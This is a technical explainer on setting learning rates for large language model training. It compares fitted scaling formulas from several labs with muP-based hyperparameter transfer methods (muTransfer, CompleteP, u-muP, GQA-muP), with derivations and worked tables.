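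$$\eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_3}\cdot\frac{B}{D}}$$

Quadrupling the batch size $B$ at a fixed number of tokens $D$ doubles the best learning rate, while quadrupling $D$ at a fixed $B$ halves it. In this derivation, both effects occur because the number of steps is $D/B$, and a run with fewer steps needs larger steps.

The derivation assumes a constant learning rate, a fixed model size and no weight decay, and it bounds the size of the gradient, not the loss. In a small test, Shulgin and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on up to 5 billion tokens. The best rate was 0.001 at a batch size of 32, 0.003 at 128 and 0.01 at 512. The best rate rose with batch size, as predicted, but it rose tenfold for a 16-fold increase in batch size, while a square-root rule predicts fourfold. Neighbouring rates in the sweep differed by a factor of about three, which is too coarse to determine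 the exponent.

Bjorck and colleagues found that doubling the batch size for their 1.3-billion-parameter model raised the best learning rate by a factor that was about the same at both token horizons they tried. A developer can therefore correct a formula for batch size with a separate multiplier, without changing the exponent of $D$.

With this correction, DeepSeek's formula is almost the same as Microsoft's. As compute $C$ grew, DeepSeek increased model size roughly as $C^{0.52}$ and tokens roughly as $C^{0.48}$. Putting these into Microsoft's formula gives a learning rate that falls as $C^{-0.27}$, more than twice as steep as DeepSeek's $C^{-0.125}$. But DeepSeek's batch size also grew, as $C^{0.33}$, and scaling the rate with its square root adds about 0.16 to the exponent, which gives $C^{-0.11}$.

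The same calculation explains only part of StepFun's result. StepFun's batch size grows as $D^{0.571}$, which contributes a factor of $D^{0.29}$ to the learning rate and almost cancels Microsoft's $D^{-0.32}$. The best rate should then hardly depend on the horizon, but in Step Law it rises as $D^{0.307}$. The derivation by Shulgin and colleagues predicts a falling rate here too. They show how a fit could produce a rising rate, for example if most of the extra tokens go into larger batches and few into extra steps, but they do not say how much of the gap this explains.

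The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the difference in level, but not the difference in slope. Li and colleagues always let the rate fall to 0.00001. Under the more common schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak, a higher peak also means a higher final rate, which keeps the loss from settling. That schedule lowered the best peak in their comparison on a 1-billion-parameter model, so a formula fitted with one schedule will mispredict the best peak under another.

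How much all this matters is easiest to see on one imaginary run, a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens:

| Company | Batch assumed or predicted | Rate | Rate rescaled to a batch of 4M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 7.3M tokens | 0.00046 | 0.00034 |
| Microsoft | 0.5M tokens | 0.00011 | 0.00031 |
| StepFun | 4.1M tokens | 0.00083 | 0.00081 |
| Poolside | 8M tokens | 0.00053 | 0.00038 |

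As published, the rates differ by a factor of more than seven. After the square-root correction, three of the four lie between 0.0003 and 0.0004. Those three agree better than one might expect, given that Poolside's formula is for mixture-of-experts models and a different optimizer. StepFun's rate is still more than twice as high. All four formulas are being extrapolated here. The run has seven times the parameters and ten times the tokens of StepFun's largest experiments, and about 140 times the compute of DeepSeek's.

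### How Poolside fitted its formula

Poolside trained Laguna XS.2, which has 33.4 billion parameters (3 billion active), on more than 30 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Laguna M.1, used a cosine schedule, but for XS.2 Poolside switched to warmup-stable-decay. Poolside noticed that carelessly tuned runs with the new schedule sometimes did worse than well-tuned cosine runs with the same compute, so it fitted a learning-rate formula specifically for the new schedule.

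The sweep described earlier covered four model sizes at six learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.006, for a total of 24 long runs. Each run had five decay phases, giving 120 final losses.

For each model and learning rate, Poolside fitted a curve through the five losses:

$$L(D) = L_0 + A\,D^{-\gamma}$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss the model would approach with unlimited data, and $A$ and $\gamma$ describe how fast it approaches that loss. Poolside also used these curves to estimate losses at 960 billion tokens, twice the length of the runs.

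For every combination of model size and token horizon, Poolside then took the best rate from a parabola fitted to the six losses, and left out combinations where the parabola was too flat (a curvature below 0.065). Finally, a linear regression on the logarithms of the remaining best rates gave

$$\eta^*(N, D) = 10^{4.488}\, N^{-0.4639}\, D^{-0.2661}$$

All these runs used batches of about 8 million tokens, but XS.2 was to train with 24 million. Poolside therefore multiplied the result by the square root of the ratio. With 3 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

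$$10^{4.488} \times (3 \times 10^{9})^{-0.4639} \times (3 \times 10^{13})^{-0.2661} \approx 0.00032$$

$$0.00032 \times \sqrt{24/8} \approx 0.00055$$

Poolside used 0.0005 to leave a small safety margin.

Poolside also tried the formula on Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens in batches of 67 million tokens. The formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00035, and Moonshot used 0.0002. Poolside reasonably calls the comparison suggestive and not a validation, since the two companies used different data, different decay phases and different versions of Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Nobody knows whether 0.0002 was the best rate for Kimi K2 either. The batch correction nearly triples the formula's result. Without it, the formula would have given about 0.00013, which is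 below Moonshot's rate instead of above it.

Other teams make different choices at each stage of the fit. *Dobb* (2026), a paper about a new optimizer, swept the learning rate at four small model sizes and extrapolated to models with 772 million and 1.56 billion parameters. It fitted all four sizes at once, assuming that their parabolas are equally steep, and resampled the data to estimate an uncertainty band for the line. The token budget grew in proportion to the number of layers, so the exponent holds only for models trained by the same recipe.

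*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) used the five best rates at each size, not only the best one, and gave more weight to better rates and larger models. It also changed the formula:

$$\eta^*(P) = a\,(b + P)^{d}$$

where $P$ is the number of non-embedding parameters and $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted. A plain power law with a negative exponent rises without limit as models shrink, but in practice the best rate levels off. The constant $b$ allows for this. It hardly matters for models much larger than $b$, but without it, the smallest models in a sweep can tilt the whole line.

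### K2-Horizon's one-term rule

A much simpler formula set the rates for models up to 375 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team swept small dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size:

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-1/2}$$

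Here $N$ is the number of active parameters, without the embedding and output layers. The table compares the rates the team used with those the rule gives if the smallest model sets the constant:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Batch (tokens) | Rate from the rule | Rate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88B | 5.0T | 8.4M | – | 0.0008 |
| 3.7B | 3.8B | 21.9T | 19.9M | 0.00039 | 0.0004 |
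| 7B | 6.9B | 21.9T | 19.9M | 0.00028 | 0.0003 |
| 32B | 32.2B | 21.9T | 19.9M | 0.00013 | 0.00015 |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7B | 21.9T | 19.9M | 0.00035 | 0.0004 |
| 375B-A23B | 23.6B | 15.1T | 33.6M | 0.00015 | 0.00014 |

The learning rates used are all within about 15% of the values the rule gives, which shows that the team followed it. Nobody swept the learning rate on the large models, so the agreement doesn't show that these rates were the best ones. All six models trained to the end, although the largest had loss spikes.

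The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, and their learning rates follow the number of active parameters, not the total. The 36B-A4B model has more total parameters than the 32B model but trained at more than twice its rate. To check this choice, the team swept learning rates on tiny models with 4 to 128 experts per layer, with each token using two. The best rates ranged from about 0.003 to 0.01 with no clear trend, and the sparsest model had the same best rate as a dense one. The team calls these results noisy, and batch size and run length varied along with the number of experts.

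The exponent of one half has a simple connection with width. The number of non-embedding parameters in a standard transformer is about

$$N \approx 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$$

If only the width grows, $N$ grows as the square of the width. The one-layer argument above gives a best rate proportional to $1/\text{width}$, which is then proportional to $N^{-1/2}$. Real models also get deeper, so this makes an exponent of $-1/2$ plausible but doesn't prove it.

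The rule has no term for the token horizon because the sweeps used a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Tokens therefore grew in proportion to model size, and the exponent includes the effect of both. Under the same condition, Microsoft's formula gives nearly the same exponent, $N^{-(0.23+0.32)} = N^{-0.55}$. But the final models did not keep this ratio fixed. Four of them trained on the same 21.9 trillion tokens, and the number of tokens per active parameter ranged from about 640 to 5,800. From the 3.7B model to the 32B model, with tokens and batch size unchanged, the team lowered the rate by 62%. Microsoft's formula would have lowered it by 39% and Poolside's by 63%. So the rule may have set the 32B model's rate too low if Microsoft's fit is correct, or about right if Poolside's is.

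Changing the rate from one model to the next also changes the weight decay, because the version of AdamW in common use multiplies the two. The team kept track of this with a timescale, the fraction of the run over which old values of the weights fade:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\,\lambda\,T}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\lambda$ the weight decay strength. The 3.7B and 32B models had the same $\lambda$ of 0.06 and the same 1.1 million steps, but the timescale was about 4% of the run for the smaller model and 10% for the larger. This was on purpose. The team wanted the timescale to be longer for models with fewer tokens per parameter, and a formula for the learning rate alone would have left that to chance.

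### What speaks for fitting

A developer can fit a formula without a theory of why the best learning rate changes with scale. The exponents capture any influence that grows steadily with scale, known or unknown, provided that the small runs resemble the large one. The formula can include the number of training tokens from the start, and the model needs no special initialization or separate rates for different layers. The fit also gives some indication of uncertainty, since points that scatter widely around the line suggest that the prediction may be unreliable.

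The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who fitted their formula to mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained these models on about 120 billion tokens and used curves like Poolside's to estimate the losses at 500 billion. Then they trained two larger models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, on the full 500 billion tokens, once with the formula's rate and once with muTransfer. The formula's rate gave clearly better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests at both sizes, and in the larger model it stayed ahead throughout training. The comparison used one team's version of muTransfer, extended to depth, weight decay and longer runs, so the result depends partly on how well they chose those extensions.

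Step Law did well on a test near the edge of its range. Li and colleagues left the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens out of the fit, then trained 120 models of that size with different learning rates and batch sizes. The predicted settings gave a loss only 0.09% above the best of the 120, while OpenAI's, Microsoft's and DeepSeek's formulas all gave losses more than 0.9% above it. The comparison favours Step Law, since the other formulas were fitted to runs with different schedules and batch sizes. The paper also misprints the constant in Microsoft's formula, which makes the result for that formula hard to trust.

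The best settings changed little with the model's design or training data. Li and colleagues built six models with 430 million parameters each, ranging from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, and the best learning rates stayed within about a factor of two. The predicted settings came within 0.5% of the lowest loss for mixture-of-experts models of 16 different designs, and within 0.25% for training data that ranged from bilingual text to mostly computer code. If this holds generally, a team could borrow a formula and skip its own sweep, but the disagreement among the four formulas above is a reason for caution.

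Teams also use fitted rates to test new training methods at sizes where a sweep would take too much compute. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) swept learning rate and batch size on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, widening each grid until the best value no longer lay at its edge. It then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with the predicted settings. All its main runs used 20 tokens per parameter, so the formula had to extrapolate only in model size, by a factor of about four.

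### Extrapolation

The main risk is that the relation changes somewhere beyond the data, which can't be detected from the fit itself. OpenAI's rule worked well enough up to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size its developers trained, but was useless at less than ten times that size. A power law can't fail as obviously because it always returns a believable number. This helps with training but makes errors harder to notice.

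Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested an extrapolation downward. They made 935 runs on tiny models, mostly with 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, far below the 60 million where Step Law's data begin. The original formula gave rates that were too high in every case, by a factor of 2.4 to 6.6 and typically by 4. Their own fit was

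$$\eta^* = 0.0985\,N^{-0.508} D^{0.238}$$

For 1 million parameters and 100 million tokens, Step Law predicts a best learning rate of 0.027, while the new fit gives 0.007. A power law still described the data, though with different constants, and the best rate still rose with the number of training tokens when the batch size was free to grow. The tiny models also trained on simple children's stories with a small vocabulary, so model size may not fully explain the gap. But Step Law's prediction is too high, as one would expect if best rates level off for small models.

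The exponent for the token horizon also varies with model size. For their smallest model, with 50 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues found best rates of 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens and 0.00061 at 100 billion, which corresponds to $D^{-0.67}$. The exponent is about $-0.43$ at 350 million parameters and near $-0.32$ from 760 million upward. They therefore recommend the joint formula only for models with at least 760 million parameters. A developer who measured the exponent on the smallest model and applied it to a large one would lower the rate far too much for longer training runs.

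However, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* also found an exponent of 0.32, using a 208-million-parameter model and a method that keeps the norm of the weights fixed during training. The paper suggests that this exponent may be universal. Two matching values are weak evidence for that, especially since the results for Bjorck and colleagues' smaller models contradict it.

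For a single model size, a formula fitted on shorter training runs can predict the best learning rate for longer ones well. Bjorck and colleagues fitted the best rates for a 50-million-parameter model at 25 billion to 100 billion tokens, then predicted those for 200 billion to 800 billion. The predictions were off by 10 to 15%. Keeping the best rate from 100 billion tokens would have overshot the best rate at 800 billion by more than 250%.

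Laguna XS.2 trained on more than 60 times as many tokens as the longest run in Poolside's sweep but had only about a third more active parameters than the largest model there, so nearly all the risk was in the exponent of $D$, the number of training tokens. If Poolside's formula was right at 480 billion tokens but the best rate fell faster after that, the best rate for XS.2 would have been lower than the predicted 0.00055. It would have been 0.00044 with Microsoft's exponent of 0.32, and 0.00021 with the exponent of 0.5 that Shulgin and colleagues derived. Both are further below 0.00055 than Poolside's safety margin of about 10% allows.

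## Transferring the learning rate with muP

muP (maximal update parametrization) rescales a model's layers so that the best learning rate should stay the same as the model grows, whereas a fitted formula predicts how that rate will change. A developer can then tune the rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived the rules for Adam, introduced the tuning procedure muTransfer and tested it on a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

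A parametrization here is a rule for changing a model's initialization, learning rates and fixed multipliers when its width changes. It doesn't specify the values of these settings at any one width, so someone still has to run a sweep to find them.

### What should stay constant

muP follows from three requirements. Activations should have the same typical size, about 1, at every width. The model's outputs should not grow with width. And every layer's weights should change as much as they can without breaking the other two conditions.

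The last requirement gives muP its name and rules out simply making every learning rate tiny. If a layer's updates shrank toward zero as the model got wider, its learning rate would matter in the proxy model but not in the target, so tuning it on the proxy would be pointless.

### The rule for hidden weights

Hidden weights are the matrices inside the transformer's layers. Their input and output vectors both get longer as the model gets wider. The earlier argument about a single output extends to a whole matrix $W$, where $y = Wx$ has $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. As before, the initial weights have variance $1/n$, and the entries of $x$ and $y$ have size about 1.

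For a single token, the gradient of the weight $W_{ij}$ is $g_i x_j$, where $g_i$ measures how the loss changes with the output $y_i$. On the first step, Adam's corrected averages are simply the gradient and its square, so only the sign of the gradient survives:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\,\frac{g_i x_j}{|g_i x_j|} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$$

The next token gives the layer a new input $x'$. The update changes the output by

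$$\Delta y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\,x'_j = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\; c\,n, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}(x_j)\,x'_j$$

The number $c$ measures how well the update lines up with the new input. If the two inputs are identical, $c$ is the average absolute value of the entries, about 0.8 for normally distributed ones. As long as $c$ doesn't depend on width, the change in the output stays the same only if $\eta n$ stays the same. This gives the muP rule for hidden weights:

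$$\eta_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{m}, \qquad m = \frac{n}{n_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{base}}$ is the width at which the developer tuned the rate, and $m$ is the width multiplier. Each later step adds a change of at most about the same size. The input $x$ also shifts as earlier layers learn, and the initial weights pass this shift on without enlarging it.

This result assumes that $c$ doesn't shrink in wider models, which means that updates stay fully aligned with the inputs. It also assumes that both models are trained on the same batches for the same number of steps, although developers usually give a larger model more data. The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam must also be small enough to ignore.

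The theory also assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, which is far from true of real runs. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, for example, had a width of 4,096 and trained for about 150,000 steps, given its published batch size of 2 million tokens. *Tensor Programs V* acknowledges the assumption and relies on experiments to show that the rules work anyway.

Kosson and colleagues call the hope that keeping changes the same size across widths will also keep the best learning rate the same "a heuristic without guarantees". *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that, in networks made only of linear layers, the best rate under muP approaches a fixed value above zero as width grows. Under the standard parametrization, it drifts towards zero.

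EleutherAI plotted the peak learning rates of GPT-3, Llama and three other model families against width. The rates fell roughly as one over the width, as muP prescribes, even though the developers had used the standard parametrization and costly manual tuning. The largest models deviated slightly from this trend, perhaps because tuning them properly was too expensive.

### The rules for the other layers

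The embedding layer keeps the same learning rate at every width, because its output doesn't change more in a wider model.

The output layer turns the final activations into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each logit is a sum over all $n$ activations, and training aligns the weights with those activations, so the sum grows with $n$. muP divides the logits by $m$ and keeps the layer's learning rate unchanged.

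Attention layers compare tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Transformers normally divide this product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This scaling is right when queries and keys are unrelated, as they are at the start of training. Training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to $d$, and muP divides by $d$ instead.

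The table shows the rules for Adam as EleutherAI writes them, with all settings relative to a base width. The initial weights have variance $\sigma^2$ at that width, and $\eta$ is the base learning rate.

| Part of the model | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, muP | Multiplier, standard | Multiplier, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 1 | 1 |
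| Hidden weights | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2/m$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/m$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | 1 | $1/m$ |
| Attention scores | – | – | – | – | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/d$ |

The matrices that produce queries, keys and values count as hidden weights. Biases and normalization layers keep the base learning rate. In this table, the standard parametrization uses the same initial variance at every width, but *Tensor Programs V* also treats dividing the hidden weights' initial variance by width as standard. Developers can also add constant multipliers, for example on the embeddings, and tune them along with the learning rate.

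Other correct muP tables can look different, because Adam ignores the scale of the gradient. Suppose a model multiplies the weights $w$ by a constant $A$ before using them. If $w$ has initial standard deviation $\sigma$ and learning rate $\eta$, the product $Aw$ starts at a size of $A\sigma$ and moves by $A\eta$ per step. Multiplying $A$ by some number and dividing $\sigma$ and $\eta$ by the same number changes neither quantity, so training is unchanged. For the output layer, a developer can therefore drop the multiplier $1/m$ and divide the initial standard deviation and the learning rate by $m$. However, taking one rule from each version gives a wrong parametrization.

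### From width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose the best learning rate in a sweep at width 256 is 0.006, and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The target model is 16 times as wide, so $m = 16$.

| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 with muP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Hidden learning rate | 0.006 | 0.000375 |
| Output learning rate | 0.006 | 0.006 |
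| Hidden initial standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Output multiplier | 1 | 1/16 |

With full alignment, one step changes a hidden layer's output by about $\eta n$, which is $0.006 \times 256 \approx 1.5$ in the small model and $0.000375 \times 4{,}096 \approx 1.5$ in the large one. With a hidden rate of 0.006, the change in the large model would have been about 25.

The attention multiplier depends on how the model gets wider. If the model gains more heads (parallel attention units) of the same size, as the GPT-3 models do, the head size $d$ and the multiplier don't change. If the number of heads stays at four, $d$ grows from 64 to 1,024. The developer then uses a multiplier of $8/d$, which matches the usual $1/8$ at the base width and gives $1/128$ for the target, compared with $1/32$ under the standard rule.

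A single learning rate low enough for these hidden layers would be 16 times too low for the embedding layer. *Tensor Programs V* says this mismatch is why a wide model with muP can beat one with the standard parametrization, even after a full sweep of the standard model's learning rate. This happened in its tests with a transformer of width 8,192. Separate rates for each layer may account for most of muP's benefit. Kosson and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which the standard parametrization with a suitable rate for each layer did as well as muP or better, without muP's special treatment of outputs and attention.

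### The muTransfer procedure

muTransfer starts with a proxy that has the target's architecture but less width. The proxy can't be arbitrarily small. *Tensor Programs V* found that settings generally transferred from models with a width of at least about 256, four layers, batches of 32 sequences, sequences of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Very short query and key vectors made the results of a sweep noisy, so the paper recommends keeping them at 32 entries or more even in a narrow proxy. It also recommends starting the output layer and the query matrices at zero. With random values there, a narrow model begins with sizeable random outputs that a wide model doesn't have, and this can shift the best settings.

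Before any sweep, the developer needs to check that the code implements muP correctly. The usual test is the coordinate check, which involves training models of several widths for a few steps and recording the average size of the activations in each type of layer. These sizes should not depend on width.

EleutherAI started from the standard parametrization, where activations grew with width, and added the muP rules one at a time:

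| Rule added | Result of the coordinate check |
|---|---|
| Hidden initial variance divided by $m$ | Hidden activations the same at the start, but growing with width after each update |
| Hidden learning rate divided by $m$ | Hidden activations stable, logits still growing with width |
| Logits divided by $\sqrt{m}$ | Logits stable at the start, growing with width after a few steps |
| Logits divided by $m$ | All activations stable |
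| Attention scores divided by $d$ | Almost no further change |

Dividing the logits by $\sqrt{m}$ works only until the weights and activations become correlated, which takes just a few steps. Queries and keys take longer to become correlated, so a ten-step check can miss a mistake in the attention rule.

EleutherAI recommends a transfer test next, which is a small sweep at several widths to see whether the best learning rate stays the same. It did in EleutherAI's own test, which used two-layer models and 33 million tokens. Another test that takes little compute is to check whether a wider model has a lower training loss at every point in the run, as *Tensor Programs V* says it should under muP with the same settings. The paper checked this for widths from 256 to 32,768 on GPT-3's training data and found only one brief exception, which it attributes to noise because each width had a single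 run.

The developer then tries different settings on the proxy and copies the best ones to the target. Most teams search several settings at once by trying random combinations, because the settings affect each other. *u-μP* (Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that such a search typically takes 100 or more runs.

Settings can also be transferred from a large model to a small one for debugging. *Tensor Programs V* describes a 6-billion-parameter model with the standard parametrization that kept breaking down in the middle of training. Transferring its settings to a 100-million-parameter model reproduced the problem. In another case, studying a copy of width 256 showed that exploding attention scores had caused a model of width 8,192 to fail.

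### Which settings transfer

*Tensor Programs V* lists the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, Adam's $\beta$ values, the initial variance of each layer and the multipliers as settings whose best values carry over to a wider model. The best values of settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off activations during training) and weight decay, do not carry over. They depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size, and muP does not adjust for the amount of data.

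The proxy can also differ from the target in more than width, with less theory to support it:

| Difference between proxy and target | Does the best learning rate carry over? |
|---|---|
| Width | Yes, supported by theory and experiments |
| Depth | Roughly, but only in transformers that normalize the input of each block; the best initial variance shifts |
| Batch size | Roughly, for the same number of steps |
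| Training steps | Roughly, in small experiments |
| Sequence length | Roughly, in small experiments |

The result for batch size agrees with the derivation by Shulgin and colleagues, in which the best rate depends only on the number of steps. The result for training steps is harder to accept, because Bjorck and colleagues, among others, found that the best rate clearly falls in longer runs. Blake and colleagues saw the best rate drift only slightly with steps and batch size but more with depth, and recommend a proxy that differs from the target mostly in width. Zhou and colleagues cite recent findings that muTransfer works mainly in the early stages of training, and that keeping the best rate the same for longer requires adjusting the weight decay.

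### The GPT-3 test

The best-known evidence for muTransfer is the GPT-3 test in *Tensor Programs V*. The target model had 6.7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The proxy model also had 32 layers but was only 256 wide, so it had about 40 million parameters.

The team ran a random search over six settings: the learning rate (from 0.0001 to 0.1), the scale of the initial weights and four multipliers. They trained 350 proxies on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion each, and about a fifth of these 467 runs diverged. The learning rate and the initial scale mattered most. The team chose a learning rate of 0.006 and an initial scale of 2.5, set the embedding multiplier to 10 and left the other multipliers at 1.

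With training compute estimated as $6ND$, the cost of the search relative to one run of the target was

$$\frac{(40 \times 10^6) \times (350 \times 4 \times 10^9 + 117 \times 16 \times 10^9)}{(6.7 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9)} \approx 0.065$$

The paper gives this as 7%. A sweep of only six learning rates on the target itself would have cost 600%.

The team then trained the target on 300 billion tokens. They also retrained GPT-3 6.7B with its original settings to rule out effects from differences in the code.

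| | muTransfer | New run with GPT-3's settings | Published GPT-3 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – |
| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Encoding of token positions | Relative | Absolute | Absolute |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Learning rate decay | Linear, to zero | Cosine, to zero | Cosine, to a tenth of the peak |

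In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage. The muTransfer model did better on most of the tests in the paper and performed about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3.

We can't easily tell how much of this comes from muP. The new run should have used relative positions, as the muTransfer model did, but the team noticed the mistake only after all the experiments had finished. The two runs also used different number formats, because the muTransfer model kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, where some gradients were too small to represent. In addition, GPT-3's original settings had never gone through a search like this one. The test does show that settings from a model 168 times smaller can train the target well, with an acceptable amount of extra compute.

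The team also didn't test whether the best settings stay the same at the full token horizon. They compared the results at 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, found them well aligned and assumed that the same settings would suit 300 billion. If the best rate falls as $D^{-0.32}$, as Bjorck and colleagues found for larger models, it drops by a factor of only 1.6 between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens. A random search over a thousandfold range could easily miss a change that small. The rate would drop by a further factor of 2.6 between 16 billion and 300 billion tokens, so the transferred rate may have been well above the best one.

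The paper's smaller tests make fairer comparisons. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, direct tuning and muTransfer had equal compute, enough for 5 runs of the full model or 64 runs of a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repeats of each search, the median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference in reliability was bigger. A quarter of the direct searches scored 33.62 or below, while a quarter of the muTransfer searches scored 35.27 or below. Copying the proxy's settings without muP made training diverge.

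"Tensor Programs V" also tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, with 256 runs of a 13-million-parameter proxy model. The search took about as much compute as training the 350-million-parameter version once. The settings it found gave the larger model a test loss of 1.683, down from 1.731 with settings that Nvidia's Megatron project had already tuned.

### CompleteP: transfer across depth

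In a transformer, each block (an attention or feed-forward layer) adds its output to the vector it received. More blocks mean more additions, and muP does nothing to compensate for them. Several extensions shrink each block's contribution:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-\alpha}\,F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters block $\ell$, $F_\ell$ is the block's computation and $L$ is the number of layers. Earlier work had favoured $\alpha = 0.5$ and argued that no $\alpha$ would let the best settings transfer fully across depth. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best settings do transfer with $\alpha = 1$, and named this version CompleteP.

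A toy model shows why $\alpha$ matters. Let each block multiply its input by two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. For the whole network to change by the same amount at any depth, each weight's update has to scale as $L^{\alpha-1}$. When both weights move, the block's output changes in two ways:

$$\underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\,(w_2\,\Delta w_1 + w_1\,\Delta w_2)\,h}_{\text{size } L^{-1}} \;+\; \underbrace{L^{-\alpha}\,\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2\,h}_{\text{size } L^{\alpha-2}}$$

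The right-hand term exists only because the weights act together, and its ratio to the other term is $L^{\alpha-1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this ratio falls from about 0.7 at 2 layers to 0.09 at 128 layers. The blocks of a deep model then respond almost linearly to changes in their weights, so the model learns differently from the shallow proxy. With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is the same at every depth.

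Dey and colleagues trained models with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best base learning rate changed with depth under the standard parametrization, muP and $\alpha = 0.5$, but stayed the same under CompleteP. When they gave every model 20 tokens per parameter, tuned the weight decay and chose the batch size based on the compute, all the methods became much less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still had the lowest losses.

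At 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP matched muP's loss with 11.8% less compute for a 32-layer model and 34.4% less for a 179-layer model. All the runs used settings tuned at two layers, so these savings assume that nobody retunes muP for the deeper model. The researchers attribute muP's poorer results at great depth to settings that no longer fit. They have not tested CompleteP on larger models.

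CompleteP also includes a rule for weight decay. With PyTorch's AdamW, cutting the hidden learning rate to a sixteenth also makes the weights decay 16 times more slowly. Dey and colleagues cancel this by multiplying the decay strength $\lambda$ by $m$. *Tensor Programs V* recommends using the same $\lambda$ at every width, but this keeps the speed of decay the same only with the original version of AdamW.

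### u-muP: low precision and shorter searches

Training with fewer bits per number is faster and uses less memory, but 8-bit numbers cover only a narrow range, and values outside it become zero or overflow. muP keeps activations from growing with width but doesn't set their size, which is why the GPT-3 test could fail in 16-bit arithmetic.

Blake and colleagues at Graphcore and Aleph Alpha combined muP with unit scaling, a method that makes activations, weights and gradients all start with a size of about 1. The combined method, u-muP, relies on the freedom to trade multipliers against initial sizes and learning rates. It gives hidden weights an initial standard deviation of 1, a multiplier of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and a learning rate of $\eta/\sqrt{n}$. The multiplied weights then start with a size of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and move by $\eta/n$ per step, as under muP.

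The u-muP paper used this scheme to train models of about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, doing about 70% of the matrix multiplication inside the transformer layers in 8-bit numbers. The loss was almost as low as with 16-bit arithmetic. On standard tests, the 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as one trained under the standard parametrization at Llama 3's learning rate of 0.0003. u-muP therefore made arithmetic and tuning more efficient here but did not clearly improve quality.

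u-muP also simplifies the search. What matters for a layer is the size of its updates relative to its weights, so under muP the best learning rate depends on the scale of the initial weights, and the developer has to search both together. With that scale fixed at 1, a sweep of the learning rate alone came close to the lowest loss after nine runs.

Blake and colleagues found that under ordinary muP, the best learning rate drifted with width in a typical training setup for a Llama-style model. They argue that *Tensor Programs V* had found stable rates partly because some of its tests used a constant learning rate and repeated a small dataset many times. The rate transferred again when they removed the trainable weights from the normalization layers and used independent weight decay, which stays the same when muP lowers the learning rate.

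The other fault is in the embedding layer's learning rate, which worked better when it fell in inverse proportion to the square root of width than when it stayed constant. In the example above, it would drop from 0.006 to 0.0015. With this change, a model of width 2,048 reached the same loss as one of width 4,096 with the constant rate. Blake and colleagues offer no theoretical reason for the change, although muP's main appeal is its theory.

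### GQA-muP: shared keys and values

Many recent models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. With $r$ query heads per key head, the key matrix has $n/r$ rows instead of $n$. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of key and value heads in a model of fixed size. Under plain muP, the best learning rate changed with this number, even though the code passed the usual coordinate check.

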